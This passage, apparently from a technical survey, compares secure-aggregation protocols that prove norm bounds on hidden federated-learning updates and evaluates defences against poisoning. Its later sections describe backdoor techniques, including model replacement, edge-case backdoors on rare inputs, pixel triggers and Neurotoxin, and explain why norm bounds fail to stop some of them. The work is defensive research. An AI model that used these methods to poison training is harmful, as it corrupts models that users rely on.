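A limit on the L2 norm takes much less work to prove than one on the L-infinity norm because it is a single inequality for the whole vector. If the limit is 6, the client with the update (3, −4, 2) has to show that 36 − 29 is not negative. It can do this by writing the difference, 7, as 2² + 1² + 1² + 1². Every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, so four extra numbers are enough for a vector of any length. With vectors of about 16,000 entries, Ma and colleagues measured 2.1 seconds for the L2 proof and 5.8 seconds for the L-infinity proof.

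Limiting every entry of a million-entry update produces a million equations. The client and server combine them into one by multiplying each equation by a different power of a random number and adding the results, as SPDZ servers do to test many tags at once. The combined equation involves the inner product of two long vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

To prove that a hidden update stays within a bound, ACORN and Armadillo use Bulletproofs, a proof system from 2018. The prover repeatedly replaces the statement with one about vectors half as long, so the proof's size grows only logarithmically with the original vector length. By Bell and colleagues' formula, the range proof for about a million entries has about 50 group elements, or 1.6 kilobytes.

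All these equations hold modulo a prime, so wraparound can make a negative number look positive. For example, −7,999 is the same as 81 modulo 101, and 81 is 9². A client could therefore pass off 50 as an entry between 0 and 10.

Real systems use a prime larger than 2²⁵⁰, so the sum of squares cannot wrap around if every number the client squares is smaller than about 2¹²³. The client therefore also has to prove that its numbers are below this limit. A very rough proof is enough, because an honest client with 16-bit entries squares numbers no larger than about 2¹⁶.

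### A rough test with random sums

The rough proof uses a random projection, which reduces a long vector to a few random sums of its entries. ACORN and Armadillo both use a version that Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky published in 2022. Let m be the number of entries, B the largest size an honest client needs and B′ the size above which the test catches a cheater.

1. The client commits to its vector and to 128 large random numbers, which will serve as masks.
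2. The server draws 128 rows of random coefficients, with one coefficient for each entry. A coefficient is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each. In practice, the client derives the rows from a hash of its commitments.
3. For each row, the client multiplies the entries by their coefficients, adds up the products and adds one of the masks. It sends the server the 128 results.
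4. The server rejects the proof if any result falls outside the window from −B′/2 to B′/2.
5. The client proves that the results match the vector and masks it committed to.

Suppose one entry is larger than B′, and consider a single row in which all the other coefficients are fixed. The coefficient of the oversized entry is 0 half the time and 1 or −1 the other half. Changing it from 0 to 1 or −1 moves the result by more than B′, the full width of the window. The result therefore can't be inside the window both when the coefficient is 0 and when it is nonzero, so the vector passes the row with probability at most 1/2.

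The rows are independent, so an oversized vector passes all 128 with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. A cheater can keep changing its commitments until the hash gives favourable rows, but even a billion billion attempts would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁶⁸.

The weakness of this test is the distance between B and B′. According to Ma and colleagues, the ratio must be at least

$$\frac{B'}{B} = 27.56 \cdot 128 \cdot \sqrt{m}$$

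The square root appears because positive and negative terms largely cancel in a random sum. With m entries of size B, the sum is usually around √m·B or less, and Ma and colleagues allow 13.78 times that so that honest clients almost never fail. The masks must be about 128 times larger still to hide the sum. The window extends in both directions, which gives a final factor of 2.

Even an honest client often gets a result outside the window and has to start again with new masks. It needs 2.7 attempts on average. Because the client sends only results inside the window, they are uniformly random and reveal nothing about the vector.

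For a million entries, the ratio is 27.56 × 128 × 1,000, or about 3.5 million. If the rule allows entries up to 10, the random test alone guarantees only that no entry exceeds about 35 million. Bell and colleagues use a smaller factor, 2,500√m, which still gives a ratio of 2.5 million.

A guarantee this loose is useless as a limit on updates, but it is more than enough to rule out wraparound. Even after adding the extra numbers for the squares, a client with a million 16-bit entries can show that every number it squares is below 2⁴⁰, far below the values around 2¹²³ where wraparound becomes a risk. The sum of squares then proves the exact limit. Bell and colleagues calculate that this combination would work even with 64-bit entries and vectors of more than 2⁹⁰ entries.

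Checking only a random selection of entries would be simpler, and the zPROBE experiments did this. Bell and colleagues object that an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount, and that a random sample would probably miss this. In a random projection, by contrast, every entry has a 50% chance of affecting each row.

### How the designs compare

RoFL, by Lycklama and others, is one of two earlier designs that also validate hidden updates with a single server. Its clients commit to every entry separately. For a vector of about a million entries, the commitments alone would take up more than 33 megabytes, whereas ACORN needs only one short commitment for the whole vector.

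In EIFFeL, by Roy Chowdhury and others, each client secret-shares its update with all the other clients, who check it together. They can check any computable condition, not only a norm bound. But the data each client handles grows with the square of the number of clients.

Armadillo avoids pairwise masks altogether. Each client encrypts its update x as

$$y = A s + e + \Delta x$$

where A is a public matrix, s is the client's secret key, e is random noise and Δ is a large constant that keeps the update distinguishable from the noise. Adding up all the ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of the updates under the sum of the keys. A key has only 256 entries, however long the update is. The clients secret-share their keys with a committee of 512 clients, who return shares of the summed key so that the server can decrypt the total.

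Encryption and secret sharing consist of linear operations, which take little computation to prove. Each client can therefore prove that its ciphertext and key shares are correct, and Armadillo needs no joint mask check. However, this approach requires the client to prove that its noise is small, because it could otherwise hide a large contribution in it. For about 16,000 entries, bounding the noise takes 6.2 seconds, slightly longer than bounding the entries of the update.

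Bell and colleagues faced the same trade-off. They developed a similar kind of noisy encryption that made masking up to eight times faster than their usual method. But with 65,536 entries, it increased the client's proof generation time from 19 to 26 seconds, so they used ordinary masks for most of their tests.

The table compares the designs. The amounts of data are for 262,144-entry updates from 1,000 clients, of whom up to 5% may cheat and 5% may drop out. Sending an update of this size without protection takes 0.7 megabytes. In the third column, m is the number of entries and n is the number of clients.

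| | Data sent per client | Client computation grows with | Rounds | Gives a result despite an invalid update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | More than 51 MB | m·n or m·log n | 6 | No |
| EIFFeL | 240 GB (extrapolated) | m·n² | 4 | Yes |
| ACORN-detect | 1.03 MB | m·log n | 7 | No |
| ACORN-robust | 1.35 MB | m·log n + log² n | 6 + log n | Yes |
| Armadillo | About 8.5 MB (estimated) | m + committee size | 3 | Yes |

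The amounts of data for the first four designs come from Bell and colleagues. The estimate for Armadillo assumes that the sizes Ma and colleagues report also apply to longer vectors. Bell and colleagues say RoFL's computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, but Ma and colleagues say it grows with the logarithm of that number.

ACORN-detect adds almost nothing to the 1.03 megabytes that secure aggregation needs without any checks. Armadillo sends much more because it uses a separate 32-byte number for every entry, while ACORN packs several entries into each number. For a vector of about 16,000 entries, an Armadillo client sends 660 kilobytes, while an ACORN-detect client in a test with 500 clients sends 54 kilobytes. Ma and colleagues describe Armadillo's communication as on a par with the best earlier work, but they are comparing how the amount of data sent grows, which hides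 this difference.

Computation is the greater burden for clients. On a laptop, an ACORN-detect client with 16-bit entries needed the following time for one round:

| Entries | Client time |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.3 seconds |
| 16,384 | 4.4 seconds |
| 262,144 | 76 seconds |
| 1,048,576 | 296 seconds |

A Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower. Armadillo clients took 1.1 seconds for about 1,000 entries and 15 seconds for about 16,000, including proofs of both norms. Generating the proofs takes most of the time in both systems.

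The server can verify many clients' proofs together because the proofs all use the same public group elements. For 500 clients with vectors of 262,144 entries each, this took 131 seconds on a laptop. The laptop ran out of memory when the vectors were twice as long, although a server could divide the proofs into smaller batches.

How much the proofs slow down training depends on how long clients spend on local training. Bell and colleagues ran four complete training tasks. For a text model with 818,000 parameters, L2 proofs increased each client's total time from 95 to 173 minutes. For a small image model with 62,000 parameters, where local training took less than a second per round, the total rose from 1.5 to 31 minutes.

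The number of rounds also matters because the server has to wait for slow clients in each one. Ma and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients and found that Armadillo finished an aggregation in 37 to 55 seconds, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. Armadillo clients do about 1.6 times as much computation but spend far less time waiting. The comparison is partly an estimate. Bell and colleagues did not benchmark ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues reconstructed its costs by counting operations.

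### Tested sizes and current models

The ACORN tests used vectors with up to about a million entries, and the Armadillo tests used vectors with up to about 16,000. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models, such as those on phones. They consider large language models out of scope because training them through federated learning is generally impractical.

A language model with a billion parameters is small by current standards, but its updates are almost 1,000 times as long as the longest vector in the ACORN tests. If computing time and data sent grow in proportion to vector length, each client would need more than three days of laptop time per round and would send about 3 gigabytes.

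Clients can avoid much of this by training an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. For an adapter with 4 million parameters, the same calculation gives about 20 minutes of computation and 14 megabytes of data per round. That might be acceptable for organisations with their own servers, but less so for phones. Bell and colleagues used a single processor thread, so parallel computing could reduce the time.

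### Privacy when the server is malicious

The proofs protect the server from clients, but a protocol must also keep clients' updates private from the server. ACORN-robust and Armadillo guarantee this privacy only if the server is semi-honest. RoFL and ACORN-detect are claimed to protect clients from a malicious server too, but Ma and colleagues dispute that anyone has fully proved such protection.

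Their objection concerns the usual way of proving privacy. In such a proof, a simulator is given only the sum of the updates and has to produce messages that the server cannot distinguish from real ones. If the simulator succeeds, the real messages reveal nothing beyond the sum.

A malicious server makes this difficult because it can choose which clients count as dropouts after receiving the masked updates. The simulator must first create fake masked updates, then adjust the masks so that the remaining updates have the right sum. In the usual proofs, the simulator does this by changing the output of the function that generates the masks.

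A commitment fixes its contents, so the simulator cannot change the clients' masks once the clients have committed to them. Ma and colleagues conclude that the usual argument does not work for RoFL and ACORN-detect, and they write that neither work contains a formal proof. Bell and colleagues say the full version of their paper does prove the security of ACORN-detect. They say their proof for a malicious server closely follows the one for the earlier protocol without input validation, which is the approach Ma and colleagues reject.

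The objection identifies a missing argument but is not an attack. Ma and colleagues also allow an exception if the simulator has a trapdoor that lets it open a commitment to a different value. Pedersen commitments have such a trapdoor, and Bell and colleagues rely on it in their proof for the mask check, so the proof may be repairable.

Armadillo would not be safe with a malicious server either. If a client's key share does not match its commitment, committee members complain to the server, with evidence that lets the server decrypt the share. A malicious server could send them an honest client's share with the wrong commitment and use the resulting complaints to learn the share.

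### Checking the bound with several servers

Some systems divide the work among several servers to avoid relying on a single one. In Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh published in 2017, clients secret-share their inputs among the servers, which jointly verify a proof that each hidden input satisfies a condition. EIFFeL uses the same proof system, but clients take the place of the servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force has since worked on a standard for this kind of aggregation, the Distributed Aggregation Protocol, which can use an updated version of Prio.

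Secret sharing removes the need for pairwise masks, so there is no joint mask to check and no leftover mask to remove when a client drops out. The servers can also calculate an update's norm directly on the shares, which moves most of the work away from the clients.

ELSA, a 2023 system by Rathee and others, uses two servers to check that a hidden update stays within a bound. The clients prepare the random numbers that the servers use for multiplications, which speeds up the servers' work. In *AlphaFL*, Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues criticise ELSA for protecting the privacy of updates without ensuring that the result is correct. A corrupt server could tamper with the sum after the clients' updates had passed every check.

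AlphaFL, published in 2025, also uses two servers but adds SPDZ-style authentication tags. Each server could calculate tags for the shares it receives, but a corrupt one might use a different share from the one the client sent. The client therefore helps to create the tags:

1. Each server agrees with the client on that server's part of the secret key. The client now knows the whole key and can calculate a tag for every entry of its update.
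2. The client splits the update and the tags into shares for the two servers.
3. The servers test a random combination of the entries against the tags and abort if they do not match.
4. They check the L-infinity and L2 norms on the shares and add up the updates that pass.
5. They verify the tags on the sum before releasing it.

This version is safe only if clients do not collude with a server, because a server that learns the key from a client can forge tags. Jiang and colleagues provide a separate protocol for cases where such collusion is possible.

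In AlphaFL, the servers can calculate the L2 limit in each round from the clients' updates and keep it secret, so an attacker cannot aim just below it. They also leave out oversized updates without learning which ones failed. An invalid update therefore does not stop the round, unlike in ACORN-detect.

Jiang and colleagues report that AlphaFL takes 25% to 79% longer to run than ELSA and needs less communication. The extra time is modest given that AlphaFL can detect a corrupt server, but the figures apply only when clients and servers do not collude.

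Any corrupt party can still force AlphaFL to abort, and the design offers no protection if both servers are corrupt, since they could combine their shares and read every update. Ma and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle in practice, because a company that runs both servers can rarely keep them properly isolated, and using an outside operator adds engineering work and operational risk. They point out that industry has consistently used a single server.

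## What a bound on updates stops and what it lets through

With the proofs described above, a server can be sure that no hidden update is larger than an agreed bound, B. A malicious client can still submit any update within the bound. The damage depends on how many clients are malicious, how many rounds they take part in, and whether honest clients' updates counteract the malicious ones.

### How far malicious clients can move the model

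Suppose n clients take part in a round and k of them are malicious. The server averages all the updates, so the malicious clients contribute the sum of their updates u₁ to u_k, divided by n. The norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms, which gives the limit

$$\left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i \right\| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \|u_i\| \;\le\; \frac{kB}{n}$$

If 25 of 500 clients are malicious and B is 1, the malicious clients can move the model by at most 25 × 1/500 = 0.05 per round. They reach this maximum only if they all submit the same update with a norm of exactly 1. The formula assumes that the server weights all clients equally and adds the average update to the model without rescaling it.

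If the malicious clients push in the same direction every round, these small steps add up to 1 after 20 rounds and 5 after 100. But if the attack makes the model worse on examples that honest clients have, their training pushes the model back. The 475 honest clients can cancel the attack with an average push of 0.053 each in the opposite direction (475 × 0.053 is about 25). If no honest client has relevant examples, the attack's effect keeps growing unopposed.

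The norm of an update also doesn't depend on its direction. Reversing the sign of every entry leaves the norm unchanged, so an update that undoes honest training passes the check. If all 500 clients would have submitted the same update of norm 1 and 25 of them reverse it, the norm of the average update falls from 1 to 0.9, and the model still improves, but more slowly.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of poisoning attacks and defences, also describes an attack in which malicious clients copy an honest client's update. The copies give that client's data too much influence, and they pass any norm check that the original passes.

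### Replacing the model in a single round

Without a bound, one client can take over the model in a single round. In this attack, known as model replacement, the client trains a model with a backdoor and multiplies the difference between that model and the current one by the number of clients. Averaging then divides the update by the same number, so the new model is close to the attacker's. The attack works best late in training, when honest updates are small.

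For example, an attacker who is one of 500 clients and wants to move the model by a distance of 2 in one round has to submit an update with a norm of 1,000. If B is 1, the same attacker can move the model by only 0.002 per round and needs at least 1,000 rounds.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested bounds against this attack. The researchers trained a classifier on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s by certain writers as 1s. Unlike earlier experiments, this one allowed some honest clients to have correctly labelled examples of the same 7s.

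One attacker took part in every round and knew the bound. By the formula above, bounds of 3, 5 and 10 limited its effect to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. A bound of 3 stopped the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A bound of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise to the model helped. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so even the bound of 3 affected few honest clients.

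### Choosing the bound

The bound B should be close to the size of a typical honest update. If B is much larger, an attacker can scale up its update. If B is too small, honest clients have to shrink their updates to fit, and the model learns more slowly.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) measured both effects on two tasks. The first was classifying digits, with 3,383 clients, 30 of whom took part in each round, and the second was classifying small photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 100 clients and 40 per round. A single attacker in every round tried to make the model classify 7s as 1s or green cars as birds.

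| L2 bound | Digits | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Too tight, so training slows down | 0.1 | 1 |
| Stops the backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy | 1 | 5 |
| Too loose to stop the backdoor reliably | 10 | 30 |

The right bound depends on the model, the training settings and the clients' data, so it differs between tasks. It also changes during training, because honest updates usually shrink as the model improves. A fixed bound therefore gives attackers relatively more influence in later rounds.

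Lycklama and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the bound in every round. Clients report the norms of their updates, and the server sets the bound at 1.5 times the median. The median alone would be too strict because half the updates exceed it. In the tests, this rule produced bounds of 0.24 to 0.86 for digits and 1.96 to 2.81 for photos. It stopped both backdoors without slowing training.

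Clients can lie about their norms, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) criticises the rule because colluding clients could shift the median. But the shift is small when there are few attackers. If 25 of 500 clients report enormous norms, the median moves from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of the honest values, and if 200 do, to about the 83rd. In AlphaFL, the servers calculate the limit from the secret-shared updates instead of relying on reported norms.

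A well-chosen bound need not reduce accuracy. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 clients and no attackers, and reached 86.6% accuracy with and without a bound. But average accuracy can hide the effect on individual clients. A client with unusual data may need a large update to teach the model something new, and shrinking that update reduces the client's influence.

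*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) assumes that honest updates always satisfy the rule. The rule is public, so a client can check its own update before sending it. *EIFFeL* argues that a client whose update fails has no incentive to take part in that round.

A single bound may not work at all without a central server. In peer-to-peer training, each participant averages its neighbours' updates. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) found one common bound ineffective against backdoors in this setting. It proposed two bounds instead, one for neighbours' updates and one for the participant's own model. The tighter the bound on neighbours' updates, the more test accuracy fell.

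### Attacks on overall accuracy

Norm bounds have performed best against untargeted attacks, which are meant to make the model worse in general. Nearly every honest client has data that counteracts such an attack.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on these attacks assumes unrealistically powerful attackers. Many papers let the attacker control 25% of clients. For Google's Gboard keyboard, with about a billion installations, that is 250 million devices. The researchers consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who corrupt clients' data. They put the limit at 0.01% for attackers who submit crafted updates, because those attackers have to break into the devices.

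The tests used handwritten characters, photos and shopping records, with at least 1,000 clients in total and 25 to 50 in each round. The attackers knew the bound and tailored their updates to it. With up to 1% of clients compromised, the attacks reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on all three datasets. The attacks became effective when the attackers controlled about 10% of clients.

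In a longer test, Shejwalkar and colleagues ran the strongest attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised. Accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points under the norm bound, and did not fall under two more elaborate defences that compare clients' updates with each other. By the kB/n formula, the attackers could have moved the model by up to 5B in total, so the honest clients must have undone much of the damage.

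Shejwalkar and colleagues also claim that plain averaging without any bound is highly robust in practice, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their introduction, they report that accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients submitted crafted updates, but in their results section they put that loss at about 2 percentage points. They also score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that performed well early on and was then ruined would keep its high score.

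Lycklama and colleagues repeated the strongest of these attacks on their two tasks. Under reasonably tight bounds, it reduced accuracy by less than 6% after 500 rounds. It became effective only when the bound was at least 30 times the median norm, whereas backdoors succeeded at 15 times the median. A bound tight enough to stop the backdoors tested so far should therefore also limit attacks on overall accuracy.

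In EIFFeL's best-known result, a digit classifier trained with 100 clients and 10% poisoning reached the same accuracy as one trained without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per iteration. But EIFFeL can enforce many kinds of rules and removes any update that breaks them, so this result is not evidence for norm bounds in particular.

Bell and colleagues summarise the EIFFeL experiments that used norm bounds, which covered five untargeted attacks and two backdoors. For the backdoors, the gap between the model's accuracy on its main task and its accuracy on the attacker's task grew from roughly 10% to over 80%.

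The good result at 10% poisoning seems to conflict with Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that attacks become effective at about that level. One likely reason is that they designed their attacks to do as much damage as possible within the bound. Recognising handwritten digits is also an easy task, so a model can tolerate more interference.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

A norm bound works much less well if the attacker targets inputs that honest clients hardly ever see. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) call such attacks edge-case backdoors in *Attack of the Tails*. The targeted inputs come from the tails of the data distribution, so they are rare or missing in the training and test data, although the model would normally classify them correctly.

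In one experiment, the attacker labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many aeroplanes but none in Southwest's colours. In a second experiment, the attacker labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Few users would notice such errors, but Wang and colleagues warn that the same method could target small groups of people, such as those who wear a particular ethnic dress.

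The attacks succeeded on five image and text tasks when the attacker controlled 0.5% to 1% of clients. Wang and colleagues also tested several defences with one attacker taking part in every tenth round. Norm bounds did not stop the backdoors, even when the attacker only mislabelled its data and trained as instructed. Attackers that took part less often needed more rounds but eventually succeeded.

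The attack was weaker when honest clients held correctly labelled examples of the same rare inputs. When they held 90% of these inputs, the backdoor was much less effective than when only the attacker had any. When they held half, it was still fairly strong. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which the malicious push keeps growing unless honest clients' updates oppose it.

Lycklama and colleagues compared common and rare inputs. The rare inputs were European-style 7s, which are often written with a crossbar, and the Southwest planes. The attacker controlled one client per round, and the bound was 1.5 times the median.

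| Attack under a norm bound | Digits | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Common inputs, one round | Fails | Fails |
| Rare inputs, one round | Fails | Fails |
| Common inputs, every round | Success stays below 10% | Success stays below 10% |
| Rare inputs, every round | 50% success after 75 rounds | 50% success after 500 rounds |

The bound stops backdoors on both common and rare inputs if the attacker has only one round. Over many rounds, honest clients keep correcting errors on common inputs but do little to correct errors on rare ones. In tests without a bound, a backdoor for ordinary 7s almost disappeared within a few rounds, while one for European-style 7s lasted at least 200 rounds.

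An attacker can make common inputs rare by altering them. When Lycklama and colleagues added a small pixel pattern to ordinary images, the backdoor's success rate rose by more than 85% for digits and 25% for photos. No honest client had examples that contained the pattern. The gap therefore includes the classic backdoor with a trigger, as long as the attacker can add the trigger to the inputs it wants misclassified.

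An attacker that controls enough clients in each round can plant a backdoor even for common inputs. For digits, the attack's success rate was close to zero with up to 6.6% malicious clients per round but exceeded 50% with 26.7%. For photos, it stayed low with up to 5% malicious clients and exceeded 50% when half the clients were malicious.

Tightening the bound further is not a good solution. Honest clients also need many small updates to teach the model about rare cases, and a bound tight enough to block the backdoor would block this learning too.

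### Keeping only the largest changes

Bell and colleagues mention a proposed defence against rare-input backdoors that combines a norm bound with sparsification, which keeps only the largest entries of an update and sets the rest to zero. Zhang and colleagues describe Neurotoxin, an attack that hides a backdoor in parameters that honest clients seldom change, and explain why this defence might help. Most of the honest clients' combined update is concentrated in a few parameters. If the server kept only the largest entries of the sum of the clients' updates, it would discard small changes elsewhere, including many of the attacker's.

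The server could do this without seeing individual updates, so the method is compatible with secure aggregation. But honest clients with rare data may also make small changes to seldom-used parameters, and the server would discard those too. Bell and colleagues give no results for the defence, so their paper is not evidence that it works.

More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. Jiang and colleagues, whose AlphaFL system relies on norm checks, acknowledged in 2025 that backdoors on rare inputs can survive such checks, citing the experiments by Wang, Lycklama and their colleagues rather than new tests. Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers usually test defences in isolation against only a few attacks. They built a common benchmark with 15 attacks, including edge-case backdoors and Neurotoxin, and 17 defences.

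The main experiments on norm bounds date from 2019 to 2022 and used small models, such as a five-layer network for recognising digits. They do not show which bounds would work for fine-tuning a large language model.

### Are norm bounds enough in deployed systems?

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that a norm bound is enough to protect deployed systems with many clients, but they considered only untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues, who studied backdoors, doubt that federated learning in its current form can be both fair and robust. The conclusions are compatible because they concern different attacks.

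Lycklama and colleagues accept that a persistent attacker can plant a backdoor for rare inputs, but they consider this unlikely in large deployments. The server picks clients at random from a huge pool, so an attacker with a few devices may be selected once but rarely again. With a bound on updates, that single contribution has almost no effect. To take part regularly, the attacker would need more than 1% of all clients, or about 10 million devices for an app with a billion users.

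Their own results allow a rough check of this argument. In the digit test, the attacker controlled one of 30 clients for 75 rounds, so it could push the model by up to 75/30 = 2.5 times the bound in total. In the photo test, the figure was 500/40 = 12.5 times the bound. An attacker with 0.1% of all clients can push the model by an average of 1/1,000 of the bound per round, however many clients the server selects. It would need 2,500 rounds to reach the digit test's total and 12,500 to reach the photo test's.

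This is only an estimate, because the bound changed during those tests and honest clients might undo more of the attack over a longer period. It suggests that random selection greatly slows the attack but may not stop it in a system that trains for thousands of rounds.

The argument also depends on attackers being unable to create fake clients easily. Shejwalkar and colleagues state this assumption and say that a company unable to keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* points out that fake clients would make it easier to target rare inputs and to manipulate the median.

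When only a few organisations train a model together, every member usually takes part in every round. In a group of ten hospitals, one malicious member supplies 10% of each average, three times the attacker's share in the digit test. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider crafted updates unlikely in such groups because the members have contracts and professionally maintained systems, and a cheater would risk legal action. If a member cheats anyway, a norm bound alone would probably not prevent a backdoor on rare inputs.

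## Testing whether a hidden contribution harms the model

An update that reverses honest training has the same norm as the honest one, so a norm bound cannot detect it. Detecting it requires testing how the contribution affects the model or compares with other contributions. The parties can test the training data before training, each client's update during a round, or the new model at the end of the round.

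Testing individual updates conflicts with ordinary secure aggregation, in which the server learns only their sum. Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues (2023) say in *SAFEFL* that this conflict is why few systems protect against both poisoning and data leaks. Clients can avoid the conflict by secret-sharing their updates among several servers, which then run the test under MPC.

### Trying an update on other clients' data

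The most direct test applies a client's update to the current model and measures whether accuracy improves. The server in federated learning usually has no private data for this, and a public dataset may not resemble the clients' data. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, use the other clients' data instead. Each client secret-shares its update and a small random sample of its training examples among a few servers. The servers then test each update on shares:

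1. They pick a random committee of clients. If c clients may be malicious, the committee has 2c + 1 members, so most of them are honest.
2. For each member, they measure the updated model's accuracy on that member's sample and subtract the current model's accuracy.
3. They sort these scores, drop the c/2 highest and the c/2 lowest, and average the rest.
4. They also compare the update's norm with a limit based on the median norm of all updates.

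The servers rank the updates by average score and keep as many as the expected number of honest clients, for example 90 out of 100. They multiply each update by a hidden 1 or 0 and add up the results. Nobody learns the scores or which clients the servers left out.

Dropping the highest and lowest scores limits the influence of committee members who supply misleading samples. Suppose two of 20 clients are malicious, so each committee has five members. An honest update scores 1, 2, 2 and 3 percentage points on four honest samples, and a malicious member's sample brings the fifth score to −100. Without the highest and lowest scores, the average is 1.7. But if both malicious clients are on the committee and the honest scores are 1, 2 and 3, only one of the two scores of −100 is dropped. The average falls to −32, and the honest update drops to the bottom of the ranking.

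With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the servers drop the five highest and five lowest scores. The method then has trouble only if a committee includes at least six malicious clients. If the servers draw committees at random from all clients, this happens for about one update in 190.

Choi and colleagues allowed for this in their strongest attack. The malicious clients knew the rules and tailored their updates to them. They could also set every score based on their own samples to the most extreme value. The table shows the model's accuracy after 500 rounds with 100 clients, ten of them malicious.

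| Defence | Handwritten digits | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound based on clients' norms | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Norm bound based on public data | 45.4% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Distance from a public reference update | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Similarity to the previous round's update | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| SLVR | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |

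The paper reports an improvement of up to 50% on CIFAR-10. SLVR was 51.5 percentage points ahead of the norm bound based on clients' norms and 44.2 points ahead of the best alternative. Against three simpler attacks, most of the defences performed about equally well.

The norm bounds did much worse here than in most experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found that attacks became effective only when about 10% of clients were malicious. SLVR's advantage therefore matters most for small groups, where a few members make up a tenth of the total.

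All the attacks in these tests aimed to reduce overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary data almost unchanged, so an update that plants one could score well on every honest sample.

Choi and colleagues also tested what happens when honest clients' data changes. They started with 100 clients holding handwritten digits and switched 20 of them to photographed house numbers every 100 or 250 rounds. Norm bounds rejected the switched clients' updates because they were unusually large, while SLVR kept learning. However, the researchers turned off SLVR's own norm bound for this experiment, although they used it against the attacks, so they have not shown that a single configuration can handle both attacks and changing data.

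Running a neural network on shares is also slow. On a laptop simulating three semi-honest servers, the accuracy test for an image network and 20 clients took 7 minutes over a fast local connection and 58 minutes over a slower one. These times seem to cover the committee for only one update, because for smaller models they grow roughly in proportion to the committee's size. If so, testing all 20 updates one after another over the slower connection would take about 19 hours, although the servers could run many tests in parallel.

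The timing tests used only ten examples per client, so accuracy on a sample could change only in steps of 10 percentage points. A version that scores the model's confidence instead of its accuracy took about half as long and was similarly robust.

### Comparing an update with a trusted direction

A cheaper test needs only one clean dataset. In FLTrust, a method by Cao and others, the server trains the current model on a small set of trusted examples and obtains a reference update r. It gives each client's update u a weight that depends on the angle between the two:

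$$\text{weight} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{u \cdot r}{\|u\|\,\|r\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity. It is 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The server also scales every update to the length of the reference before calculating the weighted average, so a client gains nothing by sending a larger one.

For example, if the reference is (3, 4, 0), the reversed update (−3, −4, 0) has a similarity of −1 and gets a weight of 0. The update (3, 4, 2) has a similarity of 0.93, even though it changes a third parameter that the reference does not change. That change could be part of a backdoor. An honest client whose rare data produces the update (0, 0, 5) gets a weight of 0. The test can therefore exclude useful information while letting a harmful change through.

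Gehlhar and colleagues compared 14 ways of combining updates under seven attacks. Thirty clients, six of them malicious, trained a linear model to recognise people's activities from smartphone data. Plain averaging reached 97% accuracy without an attack and fell to 69% in the worst case. FLTrust, whose server had 100 trusted examples, never fell below 92%. Only two other methods, FLAME and DnC, stayed within 5 percentage points of the 97%.

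Some defences made the model less accurate than plain averaging did. When malicious clients mislabelled their data, accuracy was 74% with plain averaging but fell to 2% with a defence called CONTRA.

The comparison measured only accuracy, so although plain averaging kept 95% accuracy under the one backdoor attack included, we can't tell whether the backdoor worked. FLTrust's good results may not carry over to larger models. The similarity test in the SLVR experiments used a different reference, the previous round's update, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 22% under attack.

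Gehlhar and colleagues also ran FLTrust under MPC. The table gives the averages per training round.

| Servers | Data exchanged, plain averaging | Data exchanged, FLTrust | Time, plain averaging | Time, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, semi-honest, at most 1 corrupt | 0.02 GB | 0.3 GB | 9 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 3, malicious, at most 1 corrupt | 0.08 GB | 1.3 GB | 24 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2, malicious, at most 1 corrupt | 24 GB | 382 GB | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
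| 3, malicious, at most 2 corrupt | 73 GB | 1,144 GB | 6 minutes | 21 minutes |

In each case, FLTrust requires about 16 times as much data as plain averaging. With three servers, at most one of them malicious, it still takes only about half a minute. Protection against two corrupt servers would be hard to justify for such a small model.

Several designs move some of the work to the clients. In *ByzSFL*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have each client calculate its own FLTrust weight and prove in zero knowledge that the weight is correct for its encrypted update. They report that this is about 100 times faster than existing methods. But a client needs the reference update to calculate its weight, so an attacker can tailor its update to that reference.

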